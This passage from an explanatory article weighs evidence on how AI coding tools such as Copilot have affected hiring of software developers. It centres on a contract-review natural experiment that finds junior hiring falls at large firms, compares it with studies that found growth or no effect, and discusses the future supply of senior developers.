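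It also suggests that the ADP figures may miss some of the new jobs. The main ADP sample contains few very small firms and none founded after January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that young workers may be moving to businesses outside the sample. But they got similar results when they let firms enter and leave it, and they cite research suggesting that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people, so new firms may not hire enough young workers to make up for the decline elsewhere.

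### Where will experienced developers come from?

Every senior developer was once a beginner whom somebody paid to learn. Suppose 100 people start as developers each year, 10% of those remaining leave the occupation each year, and it takes five years to become senior. Each year's group would then produce 59 senior developers. If firms hired only 80 beginners, the group would produce 47. The shortage of 12 senior developers would not appear until five years after the hiring cut, and training replacements would take another five years.

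A single company has little reason to prevent this. Suppose a junior's first year costs $100,000 in pay and senior colleagues' time, and the junior used to deliver $90,000 worth of routine work. The company therefore paid $10,000 to train a future senior. If agents can do the same routine work for $20,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the company, and training costs $80,000. The company recovers that money only if the junior stays, and a rival that has trained nobody can afford to offer a higher salary, so each firm is better off if others do the training.

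Several things could prevent or ease a shortage of senior developers. If seniors become scarce, their pay should rise until training beginners is worth the expense again. Juniors may learn faster with AI, and companies may find new tasks for them or require them to stay longer in return for training. Westby and colleagues expect that lower costs could eventually create new entry-level work. Agents may also become good enough that companies need fewer seniors, which would make the shortage less of a problem for employers but would hardly help developers.

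There is little evidence that employers are starting to hire more young developers again. In its October update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the declines for young workers in occupations exposed to AI were deepening. Most of the recovery in developer vacancies has been in senior roles. The most hopeful sign is that some small firms are hiring graduates to introduce AI, but so far only a few accounts support this. Employers are also under little pressure to change yet, because the number of experienced developers in the payroll data is still growing.

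Graduates can't wait for a shortage of developers to help them. Earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite found that people who graduate into a weak job market earn less for years afterwards, and some never return to the field they trained for. By 2031, many of the people who would have become experienced developers may be working in other fields, leaving employers with fewer to hire.

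## How much of the fall in hiring did AI cause?

AI coding assistants probably caused between a tenth and a half of the fall in hiring of technical workers at large firms from 2022 to 2024. Technical workers here are people who build, test, run or secure software, including software engineers and cybersecurity staff. The estimate of a tenth to a half comes from Raymond and Dillon, whose study is the best on the question because it comes close to an experiment. Most other studies compare firms or occupations that already differed before AI arrived, and their results range from large job losses to strong growth.

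### Why simple comparisons mislead

Hiring started to fall before companies could buy AI coding tools. At the 5,414 firms that Raymond and Dillon follow, monthly technical hires rose from 2.5% of technical staff to 3.0% during 2021, then began falling in March 2022, when interest rates started to rise. GitHub released Copilot for large companies ten months later. The monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, and Copilot can't have directly caused that drop.

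Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't creates a different problem, because the buyers were already growing faster. Their headcount rose 10.5% in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4% at the other firms. The buyers were also more than twice as large on average, and technical workers made up a larger share of their staff.

Suppose Copilot has no effect on jobs. Comparing companies that bought it with companies that didn't can still suggest that it destroys or creates them. For example, a growing company with 100 developers hires 30 and loses 15 in a boom year, which leaves it with 115. The next year it buys Copilot, hires 16 and loses 15, and ends with 116. Another company never buys Copilot, starts with 100 developers, and hires and loses 15 every year. Copilot seems to destroy jobs if we compare hires, which nearly halved at the first company and stayed level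 at the second. It seems to create jobs if we compare headcount, which rose by 16 over the two years at the first company and didn't change at the second.

Raymond and Dillon found this contradiction in their own data when they tried the usual comparisons.

| Comparison | Technical hires | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Firms before and after they bought Copilot | −5% | +2% |
| Buyers and non-buyers, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10% | +7% |

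All four figures are statistically significant, so a larger sample would not help. A researcher who looked only at hires would conclude that AI cuts jobs, but headcount alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

To get around this, a researcher needs something that led some firms to buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon used the way large companies buy software.

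All the firms in the study already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code, which is not an AI tool. About once a year, GitHub's sales staff and the customer's purchasing team review the contract, change the number of licences and discuss new products. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to check a new tool before developers can install it. The contract review already brings these people together, whereas a company that wants Copilot at another time has to write a separate business case and wait for each department.

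Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records of December 2022, a month before Copilot went on sale to large companies. Most of these dates depend on when the firm first signed its contract, often years earlier, so nobody chose them with Copilot in mind. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an occasion to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November. The study compares hiring at firms that have had their review with hiring in the same month at firms still waiting for theirs.

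The comparison is fair only if firms with early and late reviews would otherwise have hired alike. Before Copilot, the two groups had similar hiring rates, shares of junior staff and mixes of industries. They differed in size because GitHub's salespeople used to sign their biggest customers early in the year, but allowing trends to differ by firm size and industry barely changed the results for total hiring. Firms also didn't rush to buy Copilot before their reviews, as about 4% of those without it bought it in each earlier month and the share jumped only in the review month.

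### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

Four quarters after a review, firms were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one. Most firms therefore made the same choice about Copilot with or without a review, either because they had already bought it or because they still didn't want it. As a result, the average difference in hiring between the two groups understates the change in hiring at firms that bought Copilot because of the review.

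Imagine 1,000 firms that have had their review and 1,000 that haven't. After a year, 215 more firms in the reviewed group have Copilot, and the group as a whole hires about 7% fewer technical workers a quarter. If a review affects hiring only through Copilot, the other 785 firms hire as they would have anyway, so those 215 must account for the whole difference. Dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of Copilot at those firms:

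effect of Copilot on hiring = (effect of a review on hiring) / (effect of a review on adoption) = −0.073/0.215 = −0.34

The hiring figures are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. A change of −0.34 means hiring falls to e^(−0.34), or 0.71, of its previous level. This is a 29% fall, from about 55 technical hires per firm each quarter to 39.

By coincidence, average technical hiring at these firms also fell by about 29%, from 55 a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. That is the total fall at all the firms, whatever caused it, while the earlier 29% is an estimate for firms that bought Copilot because of a review.

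The 95% interval for this estimate runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the quarterly data alone can't rule out that Copilot had no effect on total technical hiring. The monthly data give somewhat stronger evidence. Twelve months after a review, hiring was a statistically significant 7.6% lower, and the same kind of calculation gives a fall of 34% at the firms that bought Copilot. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon put the fall at 36%, so later revisions to the data and sample have changed the result little.

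Dividing by 0.215 also multiplies any mistake by almost five. If contract reviews lowered hiring by 2% for some reason other than Copilot, the calculation would wrongly add about nine points to Copilot's effect. For example, a company might review its contracts when it sets budgets and hiring targets.

Raymond and Dillon checked for this in several ways. In one check, they looked at reviews from a year earlier, when Copilot was not yet on sale to large companies, and found no significant effect on hiring. This check is limited because it can follow firms for only two quarters, and most of the fall in hiring after the later reviews came in the third and fourth. After two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower following the earlier reviews and 5% lower following the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

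Accountants are a better check because almost all the firms employ them, and a general hiring freeze or budget cut would probably have affected them too. Firms hired slightly more accountants after a review, though the increase was not significant. The delay before developer hiring fell is also some evidence against a budget cut, since a budget decision made at the review should affect hiring soon afterwards, while a new tool takes months to reach developers.

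### Fewer hires, but how many fewer staff?

Raymond and Dillon found no significant change in separations or in the total number of technical staff a year after a review. Firms advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs, a marginally significant fall, and took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find candidates. The adjustment seems to have hurt people looking for jobs.

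Copilot may have reduced the size of technical teams by too little for the study to detect. The average firm in the study has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or about 2% of technical staff. The estimated fall in headcount was 1.6%, which is consistent with this but hard to distinguish from zero. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap would take about two years to become detectable.

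Those figures are averages over all reviewed firms, most of which did nothing different because of the review. At a firm that bought Copilot because of it, 16 fewer hires a quarter would be 64 fewer a year, or nearly 8% of technical staff, if the effect lasted all year and nothing else changed. The effect on departures is similarly uncertain. Across all reviewed firms, the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%, but for firms that bought Copilot because of the review, the interval runs from a fall of 28% to a rise of 89%. The study found no sign of mass layoffs, but it can't exclude a moderate increase in departures.

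### Junior developers lost the most

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of jobs that started before Copilot's release and estimate how much of each job was coding. Software engineering scored highest, at 47%, followed by application development, data engineering and quality assurance. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineering scored between 5% and 19%.

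Hiring fell in junior jobs with a lot of coding, and neither seniority nor the amount of coding was enough on its own to predict the fall. After a review, junior hiring in the four most code-heavy roles fell by about 16% relative to the other four. This is the study's firmest result, because chance is very unlikely to explain it and it doesn't depend on the division by 0.215. It also weakens the objection that firms always stop hiring beginners in a slump, since a slump should have hurt junior cybersecurity engineers too.

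The table shows the estimated effect of Copilot on quarterly hires at firms that bought it because of a review.

| Hires | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon describe hiring of experienced software engineers as stable. The data are compatible with that, but also with a substantial fall or rise. The contrast between junior and experienced hires is better supported than the estimate for either group alone.

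Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles. The estimates imply that Copilot reduces this share to 52%. Some beginners may therefore still enter technology through other work, such as systems or cybersecurity.

Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, the people they hired had finished their first degree about 1.3 years longer ago, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Hires from outside the company fell by 13%, while the number of people moving into these jobs from inside did not change significantly.

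A shift this large is hard to believe. These are again averages over all reviewed firms, and only about a fifth of them bought Copilot because of the review. If the reviews worked only through Copilot, experience at those firms would have had to rise by almost seven years, on top of a previous average of 8.7. Degree dates are also missing for about half of the jobs in the data. Firms may well have raised their requirements, as other firms did in the job advertisements that Westby and colleagues studied, but probably by much less.

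Another fear is that AI will move jobs abroad by helping developers in cheaper countries understand unfamiliar code and communicate with headquarters. Raymond and Dillon checked this for India, where more than half of the firms had technical staff, and found no sign of a shift. They estimated a fall of 6% in India and 3% in the firms' home countries, but the margin of error for India is so wide that there could have been a large movement in either direction.

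### How much of the total fall this explains

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring per firm fell by 16.1 people a quarter. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of this fall in three ways, each assuming the effect applies to a different set of firms.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm cut hiring by the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
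| Only firms that bought Copilot because of a review cut hiring | 3 | 19% |
| Every firm with Copilot cut hiring by the same proportion | 8.1 | 51% |

The highest figure can be checked roughly. About half of the firms had Copilot by 2024, so a 29% cut at those firms is about half as large as a 29% cut at all firms.

Raymond and Dillon conclude from this that wider contractions explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Possible causes include higher interest rates, overhiring during the pandemic and the change in tax rules. The conclusion seems likely, given how sharply hiring fell at firms without Copilot, but "at least" is too strong because firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have cut hiring by more than the others. Raymond and Dillon accept that their highest figure is not a true upper limit. Those early buyers may instead have cut hiring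 by less, because they used weaker versions of the tool or used it to build more.

The calculation also counts only Copilot's effect. If a manager stopped hiring because of ChatGPT or a speech about AI, that drop would be part of the remainder, along with the effect of interest rates. AI's total effect on hiring could therefore be larger than Copilot's.

### What the study can't cover

The firms average 8,284 employees and 47 years in business. A 20-person start-up has no purchasing department and may use the time it saves to build more. The data also stop in June 2025, before most large companies had agents. Raymond and Dillon think agents could replace more work and affect jobs at more senior levels.

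The study also doesn't measure the effect on total employment. A graduate whom a bank didn't hire may have found a job at a smaller firm. If only firms with Copilot cut hiring and every rejected candidate found a job elsewhere, total employment would not fall, although many people might earn less or start work later.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Raymond has support from a Microsoft fellowship. It isn't clear which result Microsoft would prefer, since a tool that saves on hiring is easy to sell to employers but unpopular with developers. The bigger problem is that GitHub owns the contract records, so outsiders would need its cooperation to repeat the analysis.

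### Studies that found growth

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) also studied Copilot using LinkedIn and GitHub data, in *Firms' GitHub Copilot Adoption and Labor Market Outcomes for Software Engineers*, but found nearly the opposite. Firms that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and entry-level hires drove the increase. The new hires listed about 5% more non-programming skills and no fewer programming skills.

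These findings are associations, and firms that bought Copilot were already growing faster, which could produce such a result even if Copilot reduced hiring. The findings also use a different measure, the likelihood that a firm hires at least one engineer in a month, so a firm that went from hiring ten engineers a month to six would show no change.

The most detailed study to find growth is *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). It uses payment records from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills, to identify which of 21,559 American firms paid for AI and when. It counts a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month for three months in a row. It compares adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did, which is fairer than comparing them with firms that never did.

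Among employers that adopted AI, the third that spent the most on it per employee had 10.2% more staff over the next two years than the comparison suggests they would have had without adopting it. They had 12% more entry-level staff and 7.3% more engineers. The other adopters had no significant change.

The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average and paid around $34 per employee a month for AI. That is about $900 a month per firm, a small sum to have caused a 10% increase in staff. For firms with longer records, the estimated increase reached 57% after two years, or about 15 extra people at a firm of that size, though this estimate is much less certain.

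Money from investors is a plausible alternative explanation for the hiring. A third of the adopters had venture capital, compared with under a tenth of the firms that never adopted AI. A start-up that has just raised $5 million is likely to buy AI subscriptions and hire people in the same few months, so the subscriptions would seem to have caused the hiring. Comparing early with late adopters doesn't solve this if the late adopters also buy AI when they raise money.

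Kharazian and colleagues tested whether the two groups were growing alike before adoption. Among heavy spenders, total headcount differed significantly in three of the 11 months they checked, when chance alone would produce less than one on average. But the number of entry-level engineers did not differ significantly in any month, and firms had 6.3% more of them after adoption. There was also no significant difference in the information sector, which includes most software companies and where total headcount rose 13.4%. These two results are harder to dismiss. They and Raymond and Dillon's results could both be true if small software firms use AI to expand while large companies use it to save on junior staff.

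Payment records also contain evidence that AI replaces labour. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that firms that had spent a lot on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT cut that spending more than other firms did and bought more AI. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. Stevens warns that this shows firms replacing certain labour, not a fall in total demand for labour. A company can replace its freelancers and hire more employees, so the result doesn't contradict his work with Kharazian and Simon.

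### Studies that found no effect

The strongest evidence that AI has changed little comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots can help with much of the work. Some employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots and others didn't, so the economists could compare similar workers with and without that encouragement.

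Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and their data rule out effects larger than 1%. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, but little of that saving showed up in their pay. The revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The researchers found the same among heavy users and in early-career jobs.

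The Danish result is careful, and the early-career finding is evidence against the view that AI has shut out beginners everywhere. But a small effect on total hours at a workplace can include a large effect on one kind of hire. At the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study, 64 fewer technical hires a year equal 0.8% of all staff. A researcher who could detect only changes of at least 2% in the firm's total hours would miss that drop, even though hiring of junior software engineers had fallen by 40%. The Danish workers also mostly used general chatbots, while Copilot works inside the program where developers write code.

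Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in the work people do. Employers created new tasks, such as checking AI's output and connecting it to other systems. People who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations somewhat more often, but too few moved to raise average earnings.

Surveys of employers have found similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of the surveys of 6,000 executives in four countries that found no major effect on firms' operations. Between November 2025 and January 2026, more than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and 89% said the same about productivity. The central banks that ran most of the surveys checked who the respondents were and did not pay them, so the answers should be more reliable than those from ordinary online panels.

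An executive knows how many people the firm employs but has to guess how many it would have employed without AI. If AI leads a firm of 8,000 people to hire 64 fewer developers in a year when hiring is weak everywhere, its finance director could honestly answer that AI had no effect. Most of the surveyed firms have few developers. The survey is good evidence against large effects on total employment by the end of 2025, but it contains almost no information about developers.

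Researchers writing in ProMarket drew a similar distinction for Sweden, using records covering the whole population and 4.6 million job advertisements. They attribute the general fall in advertisements to higher interest rates, but found that AI is changing who gets hired.

### Why the answers differ

Raymond and Dillon attribute much of the disagreement to two mistakes. Comparing occupations by how exposed they are to AI can count a slump in those occupations as an effect of AI, which makes AI look worse for jobs than it is. Comparing firms with and without AI can count the success of the firms that buy it as an effect of AI, which makes AI look better for jobs than it is. Many of the most negative findings do come from comparing occupations, as in the payroll study of young workers, and many of the most positive come from comparing firms.

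Raymond and Dillon, and Kharazian and colleagues, both took their employment figures from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online profiles, but their estimates had opposite signs. Different job records therefore can't be the main reason the studies disagree.

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Large firms with earlier and later contract reviews | Fewer junior software engineers hired, no clear change in headcount |
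| Baird and colleagues | Firms with and without Copilot | Software engineers hired slightly more often |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Small and mid-sized firms that adopted AI earlier and later | 10% more staff at heavy spenders, no change at the others |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers with different employer policies on chatbots | No effect on pay or hours |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' own estimates | No effect at nine firms in ten |

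Some of the studies' findings seem to conflict only because they measured different things. Junior hiring can fall sharply at large firms even if their headcount hardly changes, hours worked across the whole country stay level and small technology firms grow. Most of the remaining disagreement is between two studies of Copilot, one by Raymond and Dillon and the other by Baird and colleagues. Raymond and Dillon's findings are more believable because their review dates deal with the problem that growing firms buy Copilot first.

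Older research suggests that losses and gains can also occur inside one firm. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied AI from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand fell for the tasks AI can do, while workers moving to other tasks had the opposite effect. Junior developers mostly write code, so they may have few other tasks to move to.

### Evidence since coding agents arrived

No study seems to have isolated the effect of coding agents on hiring yet. Kharazian and colleagues come closest, because their data run to February 2026 and count payments for coding agents as AI spending. They ranked firms by spending per employee partly because high-spending firms were more likely to use agents and not only chat subscriptions. The heavy spenders grew, which is some evidence that agents don't quickly lead small firms to shrink. But the study doesn't separate agents from other AI, and its largest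 estimates depend on early adopters. Only firms that started paying by August 2024 could have 18 months of data by February 2026, and coding agents were hardly in use then.

Executives expect AI to change their firms more than it has so far. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues think it will cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries, and raise productivity by 1.4%. Executives of large firms expect bigger cuts. The expected cut in the United States is 1.2%, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). American employees asked the same question expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

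Expectations about AI can affect hiring before the technology does. A company that thinks it will need fewer developers in 2028 has a reason to hire fewer graduates now, because dismissing people later is expensive and unpleasant. Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether firms cut junior hiring because Copilot was doing the work or because managers believed it soon would. If that belief was the main cause, hiring could recover at firms where the tools disappoint. If managers were right about where the tools were heading, coding agents have since given them more reason to hire fewer beginners, and may give them a reason to hire fewer experienced developers too.
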